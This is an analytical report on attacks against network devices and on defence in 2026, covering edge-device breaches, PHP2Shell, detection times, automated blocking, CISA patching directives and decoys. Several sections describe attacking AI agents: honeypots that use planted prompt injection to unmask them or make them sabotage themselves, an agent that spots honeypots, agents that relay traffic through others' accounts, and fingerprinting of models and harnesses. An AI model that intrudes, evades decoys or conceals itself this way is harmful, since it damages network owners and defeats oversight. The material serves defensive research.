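Eclypsium (2026), which sells security for network devices, reports that VPN gateways, firewalls, routers and switches were involved in 5% of breaches in Verizon's 2026 study, up from 1.5% a year earlier. Part of the increase is because Verizon no longer counts attacks on remote access as attacks on servers.

That change may explain most of it. In the 2025 edition, edge devices and VPNs were the target in 22% of the cases where attackers exploited a vulnerability, up from 3%, according to SecurityWeek. Exploitation began 20% of breaches in that edition, so exploitation of edge devices and VPNs began roughly 4% of all breaches, already much closer to the new 5% than to the old 1.5%. The big jump in attacks on edge devices therefore probably came in 2024 or earlier. In the same edition, owners had fully fixed only about 54%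 of the edge-device flaws.

### What scans find

An internet-wide scan tries to connect to every public internet address and records any responses. Exposure has fallen most over the long run for Smart Install, the Cisco set-up feature that Static Tundra has exploited for years. More than 250,000 devices were open to attack through it in 2016 and 168,000 in 2018. By about 2021, SecurityWeek reported that the Shadowserver Foundation was finding nearly 18,000, a drop of more than 90% from 2016.

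The remaining devices presumably belonged to owners who had missed or ignored several rounds of warnings, so the last few thousand may take much longer to disappear. Even that few could be enough for a spy group if they include a telephone company's switches. In July 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI were still asking owners to disable the feature on every device.

New flaws also keep adding to the number of devices an attacker could break into, so that number can stay about the same or grow even when one old weakness has almost vanished. After Cisco disclosed three flaws in its firewalls in September 2025, Shadowserver found nearly 50,000 vulnerable devices online, more than 19,000 of them in the United States, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA had issued an emergency order to patch the flaws.

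Counts of exposed management interfaces can be misleading. In 2026 Shadowserver found just over 270 exposed management interfaces for Cisco SD-WAN, a system that controls the links between a company's offices. That is far fewer than 50,000 firewalls, but each interface may control an entire company's routers. Shadowserver also scanned for NETCONF, a protocol for configuring network devices, and received about 90,000 responses. Many came from ordinary remote-login services, which look the same from outside, so the figure is not a count of exposed routers.

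Scanners can sometimes find a device without identifying its owner. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counts roughly 134,000 exposed industrial control systems, about 70% of them on consumer and mobile networks. Address records for the systems on those networks usually list the telephone company rather than the organization that installed the equipment, such as a water utility, so a warning may never reach anyone who could act on it.

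Internet-wide measurements can improve without any device becoming safer. GreyNoise, which monitors scanning and attack traffic, saw Telnet traffic drop abruptly on the evening of 14 January 2026. GreyNoise's *2026-01-14* (2026) attributes the drop to a filter, probably on the US side of the trans-Pacific cables. Six days later, researchers disclosed a nearly 11-year-old flaw in a common Telnet program that let anyone log in without a password. The filter would have kept some attackers from reaching vulnerable machines, but those machines were still running Telnet.

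SNMP is harder to scan for because a device using the older versions generally ignores a request with the wrong community string, so a scanner that tries only "public" will miss a device set to "private". For BGP, counting devices wouldn't help much, and counting the signed records used in origin validation would overstate the protection wherever providers don't check them.

### Counting agents with honeypots

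Honeypots come closest to measuring agents directly. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), Reworr and Volkov of the research group Palisade introduced a way to do this in late 2024. They in effect used prompt injection, planting text in a decoy that led an attacking language model to reveal itself. A script doesn't respond to such text because it can't interpret language.

Agents are rare compared with scripts, so even a good test can produce mostly false alarms. If a honeypot gets a million visits and ten come from agents, a test that catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags one script in 10,000 will raise about 108 alarms, about 100 of them false. To get a believable count, researchers have to check each alarm by hand or require several signs of an agent before counting a visit.

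The method has also become weaker. Developers now train models and build harnesses to resist planted instructions, so a well-made agent may read them and ignore them. Some agents avoid honeypots altogether. *Say Shibboleth* cites an AI penetration tester called Rouxii, which recognised common open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions listed the telltale signs, and 19% of the time when they didn't. A honeypot count is therefore a minimum, and it probably misses the most capable agents. A fall in the count could mean that there are fewer agents or that they have become better at avoiding detection.

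Timing can distinguish an agent from a person, as in the campaigns Unit 42 described, but not from a script, which can be just as fast. A better sign is whether each action depends on the target's previous reply. Many decoys can't show this because they return only a login page, so an agent that tries three passwords and leaves looks the same as a script that does so.

Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, divide attackers into scripted bots, language-model agents and people, and find that real honeypots mainly record large volumes of unsophisticated traffic. Agents could still be behind many serious break-ins while accounting for a minute share of requests, because a botnet can send millions of password guesses in the time an agent spends working through one company's network. The number of organisations that agents get into would be much more useful than their share of traffic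 for judging whether attacks are spreading to smaller firms, but a honeypot can't supply that number.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked before the patches were ready. Many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

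Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts came on 17 October, four days before the patches, and that mass activity began soon after the patches were released. The security company OffSeq saw its first suspicious request about 16 hours before the patches. By 22 October, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had counted millions of attempts.

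Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said that no attacks using the PHP2Shell flaws had worked so far, and Germany's cyber agency found the flaws harder to exploit than expected, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. The article also reports that Japanese banks went offline. A day later, operators of a Mirai botnet had joined the attacks and VulnCheck had found a way around a memory protection that had made them difficult, but there was still no confirmed break-in (Kovacs (2026), *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*). By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

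The time to exploit for these flaws could therefore be −4 days if measured to the first attempt, or about +5 days if measured to the first known success. A dataset that counted attempts would record PHP2Shell as a zero-day attack, although nobody had confirmed a break-in before the patches came out.

The number of attempts is a poor guide to the number of attackers. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) traced the requests on its honeypots over the first 48 hours to nine addresses, one of which sent 269 requests. The honeypots couldn't be broken into, so they recorded attempts but not whether they would have worked.

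Attacks in 2023, before capable agents existed, were far worse. Within days, attackers compromised more than 41,000 Cisco devices through a flaw in an exposed web management interface, according to ITPro's *Cisco zero-day vulnerability hits 40,000+ devices in a matter of days*. Censys had counted about 67,000 devices with that interface online, so attackers got into roughly three in five. The comparison suggests that in October 2026, the ease of exploiting a flaw and the number of exposed devices still mattered more than whether attackers had AI.

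It's hard to know how much the emergency response helped, because owners patched and restricted their sites while attackers were still struggling to exploit the flaws. Websites also have protection that most network equipment lacks. A company like Cloudflare sits in front of many sites and can block an attack on all of them at once, whereas a firewall is usually the first thing an attacker reaches. An equally serious flaw in a popular VPN gateway would be harder to defend against.

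PHP2Shell also remained a danger after October. On 26 October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* another flaw that would not get an emergency patch. The original two flaws affect versions as old as 5.4, but OffSeq lists fixes only for version 7.4 and some later ones, so owners of the oldest servers have to upgrade or stay vulnerable. In VulnCheck's 2026 data, attackers first exploited almost a third of the flaws between one month and one year after publication, a period that runs until October 2027 for PHP2Shell.

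## Detecting and responding to faster intrusions

An attacker who gets in through an unpatched flaw or a guessed password usually needs time to do serious harm. Defenders can still prevent most of the damage if they notice the intruder and respond before the attack is over. When attackers use AI agents, defenders have less time to do this.

### How much time defenders have

In 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another, according to the security company CrowdStrike (2026). That was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest took 27 seconds. Investigators had seen few intrusions run by agents by then, so defenders already had very little time to respond even without agents running the attacks.

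Breakout time also doesn't capture thefts that don't require a second machine. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group that tricked employees by phone, took over their accounts and began stealing data from online services in under five minutes.

Kutscher reports that the median dwell time, the time from a break-in to its discovery, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025 among Mandiant's cases. The rise may reflect a different mix of cases rather than worse detection, since Mandiant saw more espionage and more North Koreans working undercover as remote IT staff, and the median for both was 122 days. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43%. In 44% of ransomware cases, however, victims learned of the break-in from the attackers, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026).

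In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 40% of roughly 300 security staff said that containing a threat after detection typically takes minutes, and 38% said hours. Only 3% said seconds, down from 8% a year earlier. Stolen logins seem harder to contain. Greene (2026), in *SANS 2026 ITDR Report*, found that 68% of organisations detect attacks on their accounts within 24 hours, but only 55% contain them in that time.

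Suppose an attack takes ten hours, about as long as the ransom attack that Unit 42 investigated. It begins at 10 p.m. and sets off an alert almost immediately, but nobody reads the alert until an analyst arrives at 6 a.m., two hours before the attack ends. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) reports that investigating an alert takes roughly 75 minutes on average, which would leave the analyst 45 minutes to shut the intruder out. At the average breakout time, the intruder would already have been moving between machines for seven and a half hours when the analyst arrived.

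If the same attack took two weeks, defenders would lose 8 of their 336 hours while the alert sat unread. If it took six hours, the analyst would read the alert two hours after the attack had ended. A company with nobody on duty at night could often avoid harm when attackers were slow, but the risk is much greater when they are fast. In this example, an analyst who worked a third faster would save 25 minutes, while having someone read the alert at 10 p.m. would save eight hours.

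### Why network devices are hard to watch

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which companies install on laptops and servers, records what programs do and can cut a machine off from the network. Routers and VPN gateways typically can't run it. They also have little storage, so investigators may find hardly any evidence on a device that an intruder has controlled for months.

Spies install a backdoor called BRICKSTORM on network equipment. In the cases Mandiant describes, it went undetected for an average of 393 days. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days would by then have lost the first 303 days of evidence, including any record of how the attackers got in.

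The usual remedy is for each device to send its logs directly to a separate server that keeps them much longer. Salt Typhoon's tool tried to erase logs on the routers it passed through, but it couldn't have erased copies on a server the group didn't control. Mandiant also recommends an alarm for when logs unexpectedly stop arriving. Broken connections will set off some of these alarms, but a network engineer would want to know about those anyway.

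Even complete logs don't help much if the intruder uses valid credentials and looks like an administrator, as Salt Typhoon's operators did. A login to a core router at 2 a.m. could come from a spy or from someone fixing an outage.

Defenders have traditionally relied on lists of malicious addresses, files and tools. These lists are easy to use and rarely flag anything harmless, but Kutscher considers them insufficient because attackers keep changing their servers and writing custom malware. Agents make the problem worse because they can write a different program for each victim. They can also relay their traffic through other people's accounts, as OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face intrusion. The lists still catch careless attackers, including those who give their agents well-known hacking tools.

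Kutscher recommends looking for unusual behaviour instead. For example, an account that backs up router configurations every night shouldn't start copying traffic, and an administrator who always connects through the jump box shouldn't log in from a printer's address. This approach should suit network equipment fairly well because its routine work changes less than an office worker's. But a monitoring system has to learn what is normal, and if a spy is already inside during that period, it may treat the spy's activity as routine.

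### Whether agents are easier to notice than people

So far, agents have often been easy to notice. They left notes and web shells behind in the campaigns that Dekel and Fakterman describe, and Britain's NCSC also reported that agents were noisy. In the July case, the agent exposed its operator's files by starting a file server in its own home directory, according to IT Brew.

Attackers can fix some of these problems by telling an agent to delete its notes or making it wait between commands. One of the agents ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes. At the median human pace in those campaigns, one command every 23.9 seconds, the same work would take about five hours and 20 minutes, which is three hours longer but could still be finished overnight.

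Defenders also can't distinguish an attacking agent from legitimate automation by speed alone. A management system may log in to a thousand routers within minutes to install an update. The more AI agents a company uses, the easier it will be for an attacker's agent to pass as one of them. CrowdStrike reports that agents now trigger suspicious-activity leads at 2.5 times the rate people do. It doesn't say how many of those leads involved malicious activity, and some probably came from employees' coding agents doing ordinary work.

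Experiments with active defenders don't settle the matter either. All the attackers in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* were agents, so the results can't show whether human intruders would have been harder to find. A fair test would have the same security team face both skilled people and agents, without being told which was which.

An agent tends to read every file it can reach and try every password in it. This may be the bigger difference between agents and human intruders, and defenders can exploit it by planting false passwords.

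### Decoys that delay and identify agents

Mantis, introduced in late 2024, is a honeypot that uses prompt injection to make an attacking agent sabotage its own attack. It also has a mode that leads the agent to compromise the attacker's machine. *Say Shibboleth* warns that this could count as hacking back, so most companies couldn't use it freely.

Later decoys rely on false evidence. AgentSnare adds fake files and services during an attack, based on what the agent has done so far. When agents had three attempts at each of 15 web-hacking tasks, none exploited the real target. AgentTrap places false targets beside the real one, and reduced attackers' success rate from 95.8% to 79.2%. Both leave the real weakness within reach, so they protect the target only while the agent pursues the decoys instead.

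Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tested a defence that diverts attackers to an isolated copy of a web application. Before any attack, an AI model reads the application's source code and plants decoys, such as fake pages and passwords. An ordinary program then monitors each visitor. If a visitor uses a fake password, for instance, the program sends all their later requests to the copy, which contains only false secrets.

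Claude Opus 4.8 broke into the real application in 26 of 40 tasks without the defence and in 5 with it. ARTEX, a free attack framework that criminals and spies adopted within weeks of its release in July 2026, succeeded 20 times on the same tasks without the defence and never with it. On 20 new tasks, its successes fell from 15 to none. Nine of ARTEX's 40 defended runs on the original tasks were invalid, so the result for those tasks is based on 31 runs.

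ARTEX's exploits still worked in about half of the defended runs, but only against the copy. The defence is useful against an attacker with a zero-day because it doesn't require anyone to know about the flaw in advance. ARTEX also reported a fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, despite instructions to be suspicious of convenient shortcuts. An operator with hundreds of victims might not check such reports carefully.

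Planning the decoys cost only $2.00 to $2.40 per application. The main weakness is that an attacker's first requests still reach the real application. In the tests, the program could also always tell which requests came from the attacker, but a real intruder could change addresses and start again as a new visitor. A convincing copy of a router would be harder to make than one of a web application, because a router constantly exchanges information with its neighbours.

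A language model can also act as the decoy by generating a plausible reply to each request. Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) found in *Honeyval* that such decoys kept attacking agents busy for an average of 78.5 requests, compared with 30.7 for decoys that followed fixed rules. In most configurations, the agents recognised the model-based decoys well under 40% of the time. But at one request every 1.4 seconds, 78 requests take less than two minutes, so the delay alone does little to help defenders.

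A decoy is more valuable as an alarm. Employees have no reason to log in to a fake router or use a fake password hidden in a configuration file, so almost anyone who does is an intruder or an authorised tester. But attackers may learn to recognise decoys.

#### Working out which model is attacking

In the July case, Unit 42 could identify the attacker's model and harness because it had the exposed files. Most defenders see only the requests that reach their own systems. *Say Shibboleth* describes decoy services that lead an agent to reveal more. One provides login keys only if the agent states which model it runs on and writes a short explanation of each action, as if for a company's change records.

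The defender compares the wording and organisation of these explanations with samples from known models. Together with what the agents said about themselves, this comparison identified the right model out of 15 candidates about 90% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the models' writing still helped to identify them.

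Harnesses leave different traces. Some mask passwords before the model sees them, so an agent that tries to log in with a masked password reveals that it uses such a harness. Others time out when a reply is slow, and the decoy can measure the time limit by delaying its reply. Tests of this kind identified the correct harness from four candidates in 92% of runs.

Identifying an attacker's model and harness helps investigators link attacks and test their defences against the right software, but it doesn't identify the person responsible, since thousands of people may use the same ones. The comparison of writing also matches text to the closest of the 15 models it covers, so it could mislabel text from any other model.

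### When to block automatically

If an attack can be over before anyone reads the alert, automating the response is the obvious solution. ReliaQuest's *Threat Actors Achieve Lateral Movement in as Little as 4 Minutes* reports that containment took an average of 16 hours by hand and four minutes with automation. The difference probably overstates the benefit, because ReliaQuest sells the automation and companies may automate the easy cases first. But 16 hours by hand would be too slow for the ten-hour attack even if somebody had noticed it at the start.

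False alarms make both automatic blocking and manual review difficult. Suppose a network produces a million events a day, 10 of them malicious, and a detector catches 99% of the malicious events but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The detector will raise about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day. If it blocks automatically, about 99 of every 100 blocks will hit legitimate activity. Checking the alarms by hand, at 75 minutes each, would take about 1,260 hours a day and require more than 150 analysts.

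Running a second test on the events the first detector flagged can remove most of the false alarms. If the second test flags 90% of the malicious events and 1% of the harmless ones, about 9 true alarms and 10 false ones remain. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. An engineer repairing a router at 3 a.m. might trigger both by logging in at an odd hour and using a diagnostic tool that intruders also use.

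Real monitoring services have to filter much more than this. CrowdStrike analyses 7 trillion events a day, picks out 14 million leads and sends its customers about 36,000 alerts a year, or roughly 100 a day. That is one alert for about every 140,000 leads. Several leads can belong to the same intrusion, so the others weren't necessarily all false.

The harm from a wrong block depends on what it blocks. If each of the 1,000 false alarms made one person spend a minute logging in again, the company would lose about 17 hours of staff time a day. If each cut off a router serving 200 people for ten minutes, the company would lose more than 33,000 hours. Cutting off an administrator affects fewer people but may lock out the person who could have stopped the attack or undone a wrong block. Attackers could also set off false alarms to make a company shut down its own network.

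The safest responses to automate are narrow and easy to reverse. Software can end a suspicious session and ask for a second factor, save a device's logs and configuration before an intruder changes them, or stop a router from contacting an unfamiliar outside address. Isolating one laptop is usually acceptable too. If a protected emergency account still works, software could also block an administrator's account for 15 minutes, and longer if an analyst confirms the block. Shutting down a core router or changing its routes should normally require a person's approval, so somebody has to be available at night to give it.

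A company can also reasonably respond more forcefully when somebody uses a password that exists only as bait than when somebody logs in at an odd hour, because using the bait password is stronger evidence of an intrusion.

Many security teams already seem wary of automation. In Lemon's survey, 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge, up from 64% a year earlier. The share with fully automated response fell from 16% to 13%, and 66% had partly automated it.

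### AI in security teams and Britain's Cyber Shield

AI could shorten the time between an alert and a decision, since a model can gather and explain the relevant logs at any hour. Prophet Security, which sells such tools, found that organisations using AI reported cutting investigation time by about a third on average. For the detector with 1,000 false alarms, that would reduce the number of analysts needed from more than 150 to about 105. This is still far too many for most companies, which would benefit more from better detection than from faster investigation.

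Most security teams are still working out how to use these AI tools. The *2026 SANS Security Operations Center (SOC) Survey* found that 79% of security operations centres, the teams that monitor networks for attacks, use AI, but only 36% have built it into defined workflows. In Lemon's survey from late 2025, 16% of respondents rated AI and machine-learning tools extremely effective at identifying threats, while 43% said the same of endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools. Newer models may do better, but an assistant that reads text written by attackers is also vulnerable to prompt injection.

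The foreword to *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) argues that attackers adapt in hours while operations centres take years, and that deliberate change is often right for the centres. The case for deliberate change is good where a new tool could disconnect customers, but much weaker for simple improvements such as keeping logs for longer or having someone read alerts at night.

Britain's NCSC plans a national Cyber Shield that would pair "red" agents, which look for weaknesses, with "blue" agents, which defend against attacks in real time. The organisations that own the networks would control the agents, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Owners would also have to authorise the agents to make significant changes, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*.

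Of the plan's six capabilities, national scanning for exposed systems already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair of vulnerabilities doesn't. Futurescot reports that the others include sharing warnings between organisations as attacks happen and quickly blocking known malicious domains across the country. Blocking domains is among the easier things to automate, but it has the same limits as any list of known threats. Wrongly blocking a domain nationwide would also affect far more people than the same mistake at one company, so the national system would need a much lower false-alarm rate.

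The NCSC admits that the project faces "significant delivery challenges". Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that old equipment and slow patching would, in practice, keep defence from running at true machine speed. This is a particular problem for routers too old to receive updates, because an agent has no patch to install.

In May 2026, GCHQ's director said the national capability would be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. The NCSC's later plan gave no timeline. Attackers were already using agents against British organisations by November, so for now those organisations have to rely on their own monitoring and on whichever staff are available to respond.

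## Closing exposed interfaces and patching faster

A company with nobody reading alerts at night depends mostly on keeping intruders out. It can take login pages off the internet, require a second login factor, separate the management network, replace unsupported devices and install patches. Faster attacks make patching less reliable as a defense, but they hardly affect a login page that is no longer on the internet.

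### What each measure stops

The attacker who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in early 2026 relied on exposed login pages. In 2023, attackers got into roughly three in five of the Cisco devices that had a vulnerable web interface online. Neither attack could have started from outside if the owners had taken these interfaces off the internet. The three-in-five figure doesn't measure the benefit of doing so, because owners who close their login pages probably also patch sooner and choose better passwords.

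A second login factor can protect the logins that have to stay online, such as the VPN's. It would have stopped the FortiGate attacker from logging in to the firewalls with a guessed password. If the VPN had required it too, the attacker couldn't have posed as an employee with a stolen password. It doesn't help against a flaw that lets attackers skip the login. Hardware keys are safer than six-digit codes against attackers who record logins as they pass through firewalls, as FortiBleed's did. A program that records a code can use it in the seconds before it expires, but a hardware key signs a new challenge at each login, so a recorded response can't be reused.

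With a separate management network, an intruder who takes over an employee's laptop can't reach the routers' login pages from it. Dividing the rest of the network also slows an intruder. Suppose each machine infected by a worm infects four others. If the owner splits the network into five equal sections with no links between them, each infected machine can reach about a fifth as many others and infects 0.8 on average, so the worm dies out. Real sections need some links, though, and a backup server that connects to all of them could carry the worm across. An intruder who takes over the administrators' jump box can likewise reach every router.

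Most of the evidence for these measures comes from investigations of how attackers got in. Investigators can usually tell which measure would have blocked that route, but not how often attackers would have found another. Criminals who can't reach a login page often move on to an easier victim, so some of the attacks these measures block hit other owners instead.

### US orders on exposed interfaces and old devices

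CISA's June 2023 order on exposed management interfaces, BOD 23-02, covers routers, switches, firewalls, VPN gateways and a few other kinds of device, but not the web portals customers use to manage cloud services. It also applies to every device an agency adds later. CISA scans federal networks and tells agencies what it finds, which is sensible because an agency may have forgotten some of its interfaces. Agencies have 14 days to act after CISA notifies them of an exposed interface or they discover one themselves.

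It's hard to tell how well the order has worked. CISA must send a yearly compliance report to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the White House budget office, but the order doesn't require CISA to publish it. Censys (2023) searched federal networks for exposed interfaces soon after the order came out, and CISA told The Record that it was helping agencies fix the problem on time. Repeating the Censys search today would show whether exposure has fallen, but not whether the order caused the change.

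The CyberWire's *Dealing with exposed management interfaces* warns that removing interfaces from the internet can make remote management harder for organisations and the contractors who run their networks, which could make the 14-day deadline difficult to meet. A contractor who manages firewalls from another city needs another working way to connect before anyone closes the old one, because a mistake could lock everyone out.

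In February 2026 CISA issued BOD 26-02, a directive on edge devices that their manufacturers no longer support. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet CISA wrote with the FBI and Britain's NCSC, explains that manufacturers have stopped checking these devices for defects and patching them. The fact sheet is about state-sponsored attackers and doesn't mention AI.

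The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate* describes the steps CISA's order requires of federal agencies. Agencies had to update devices immediately wherever the manufacturer offered a supported version, unless the update would interfere with critical work. They had three months to report which devices were on CISA's list of high-risk unsupported models. They have 12 months to remove those devices and 18 months to remove all other unsupported edge devices. After 24 months, they must have a routine process for finding and removing ageing devices before support ends. Agencies bear most of the cost. The order exempts industrial control systems and other operational technology.

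An unsupported router that isn't on CISA's list can therefore stay in service until August 2027. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's best hacking ability during that year, which could make it inexpensive to look for new flaws in old equipment that will never get another patch. Eighteen months is reasonable for budgeting, buying and installing new hardware, but it's a long time to leave such a router exposed. Until the replacement arrives, CISA advises running the last supported software version. That version fixes only the flaws known when it came out, so the owner should also restrict who can reach the device.

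### The three-day deadline

CISA's third order, BOD 26-04 of 10 June 2026, sets deadlines for fixing flaws. According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), each deadline depends on four questions:

- Is the device exposed to the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Does exploiting it give the attacker partial or total control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every CVE, so an agency only has to work out whether its own device is exposed.

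AI was part of CISA's reasoning for the order. CISA wrote that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" after a patch comes out, which is a reason to patch dangerous flaws within days. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes CISA officials who said AI was also greatly increasing the pace at which people find flaws. Nobody can patch them all that quickly, so this is a reason to let less dangerous ones wait. Waiting is usually safe, since there was only about one newly exploited flaw for every 70 published in the first half of 2026. CISA's press release, reproduced in HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*, says the order was also partly a response to feedback from agencies.

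#### Two flaws under the rules

Suppose a firewall has two flaws. The first lets anyone skip the login and take complete control, and an attacker can automate the whole attack. The second reveals a few settings, and exploiting it takes some manual work. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the response deadline for every combination of answers in the decision tree.

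| Situation | Login-skipping flaw | Settings leak |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed, not in the KEV catalogue | 3 days | 60 days |
| Not exposed, not in the KEV catalogue | 60 days | Next major upgrade |
| Exposed, in the KEV catalogue | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days |
| Not exposed, in the KEV catalogue | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days |

Taking the firewall's login page off the internet gives the agency 57 more days to fix the first flaw. The agency loses that extra time once CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue, because the deadline is then three days whether or not the device is exposed. That deadline is strict but defensible, since an intruder who gets in another way could exploit the flaw from inside.

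AI agents could change which flaws count as automatable. CERT/CC counts a flaw as automatable if attackers can "reliably" automate every step from finding targets to exploiting them. A flaw that gives total control of an exposed device but takes manual work to exploit has a 14-day deadline if nobody is known to have exploited it. If agents can do that work reliably, the deadline falls to three days. CISA will have to decide how reliable the automation must be. The adaptive worm's exploits, for example, succeeded 44% of the time, which is low for a single attempt but enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

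#### How often three days will apply

At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws had a three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's KEV catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

Recent deadlines support Beardsley's first point. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines* lists nine flaws that CISA added to the catalogue between 27 November and 4 December 2026, seven of them with three-day deadlines. This is consistent with the 1% figure, which covers all the flaws at one agency, whereas attackers have exploited all nine of these. An agency might have only a few urgent flaws to fix at a time and still get a new one almost every day.

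CISA sets different deadlines even for flaws in the same product. In late November it gave agencies three days to fix a flaw in Juniper's Session Smart routers and the system that manages them. For MiCollab, an office communications product, it gave them 14 days to fix a weak-authentication flaw but three days to fix one that let attackers upload dangerous files. If CISA set these deadlines with exposed systems in mind, the 14 days imply that it judged the authentication flaw neither automatable nor able to give attackers total control.

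There are no compliance figures for the new deadlines yet, because agencies don't have to meet all of them until 7 December 2026, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, from the law firm Wiley. FedRAMP (2026), the government's approval programme for cloud services, requires cloud providers to adopt matching rules by the same date. The compliance figures may not be very accurate when they arrive. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has told CISA to fix data quality problems in its programme for monitoring agencies' networks.

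BOD 26-04 also covers only flaws with a CVE number. A weak password such as "cisco" doesn't have one, so an agency could meet every deadline in the order and still be open to the attack that worked on the FortiGates. To prevent that attack, it would have to rely on the 2023 order and on changing the password.

### Why owners are slow to patch network devices

Installing an update on a router usually means restarting it, which cuts off everyone behind it for several minutes. Owners therefore save updates for maintenance windows, scheduled times when an outage will do little harm. If a company has one window every 30 days and patches come out at random times, only about one patch in ten will come out within three days of the next window. With weekly windows, it's about three in seven. Meeting a three-day deadline therefore requires either far more frequent windows or emergency restarts. Some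 companies avoid most of the outage by running firewalls in pairs, so that one carries the traffic while the other restarts, but a small business such as a dental practice is unlikely to buy a second firewall.

Staff time also limits how fast routers can be patched. Suppose one technician looks after routers at 40 branches and needs an hour to update and check each one. A single round of updates then takes a full working week. If an update fails and a router doesn't come back online, someone has to drive to the branch, because the technician's remote connection ran through that router.

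Owners also test patches before rolling them out, because an update can change how a device treats existing rules or connections. Trying an update on one device will reveal a fault that affects every device of that model, but a small trial can easily miss a rarer fault. If an update breaks one device in a hundred, more or less at random, a trial on 20 devices has only an 18% chance of revealing the fault, and a trial on 100 has a 63% chance. A company that misses the fault and then updates 1,000 firewalls in one evening could lose about ten of them.

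A rushed patch can therefore cause the outage the owner feared, but waiting longer doesn't always help. Two weeks of testing on the same 20 devices may find little more than one day would. For a flaw that gives attackers full control, it's usually better to test the patch on a few devices for some hours, then update the others in groups, keeping the old software ready to restore. CISA recommends automatic updates on all devices. This is good advice for a small firm that would otherwise never patch, but following it is riskier for a hospital whose only firewall might restart during an operation.

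### When attackers come before the patch

If attackers are already exploiting a flaw and no patch exists, the device's owner can switch off the vulnerable feature, restrict access to known addresses or disconnect the device. Disconnecting a VPN gateway keeps staff from working remotely, but a company can set up another connection in advance for its most essential staff.

CISA warns in a release carried by HSToday that a patch generally doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. On FortiGate devices, a backdoor survived updates in 2025, and the attackers in FortiBleed reused passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The owner of a compromised device should also change every password and key it held, including those of VPN users.

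Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes the timetable that CISA recommends for the most serious flaws. In the first two hours after CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalogue, an agency decides whether it needs to check for intruders. If so, it sets up a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the affected network, a reasonable precaution given that Salt Typhoon's operators broke into administrators' mail. Within 24 hours, staff copy the evidence in the device's memory, then install the patch and begin containing any intruder. They study the evidence on the second day and write a report on the third.

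CISA puts collecting evidence first because restarting a device erases its memory, along with any malware that exists only there, before anyone can learn what the malware did. However, the device is still vulnerable while its owner waits for someone to copy the memory. The owner can often reduce this risk by first blocking outside access, which usually doesn't need a restart. A small firm with no investigators could save the logs, reinstall the manufacturer's software, look for unfamiliar accounts in the configuration and change the passwords.

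This timetable begins when CISA lists the flaw, which can be well after attacks begin. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that on 27 October CISA gave agencies until Thursday the 29th to deal with the PHP flaws. That was eight days after the patches came out and 12 days after the first known attempts. An agency that waited for the listing before acting would have been exposed for much longer than three days.

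### Using AI to find and fix weaknesses

AISI and the NCSC have worked together on how defenders could use the same models that help attackers. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three uses: hardening systems, improving the detection and investigation of threats, and automating the response. It offers guidance on what organisations could start building but does not measure how much safer they would be.

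Some of the best evidence on hardening networks comes from attack experiments. ARTEMIS found real weaknesses on a live university network, and network owners can fix the weaknesses such tests find. In another experiment, a model found a router configuration mistake that Zero Energy's designers had missed. They could have found and fixed it for a few hundred dollars by running the same model first.

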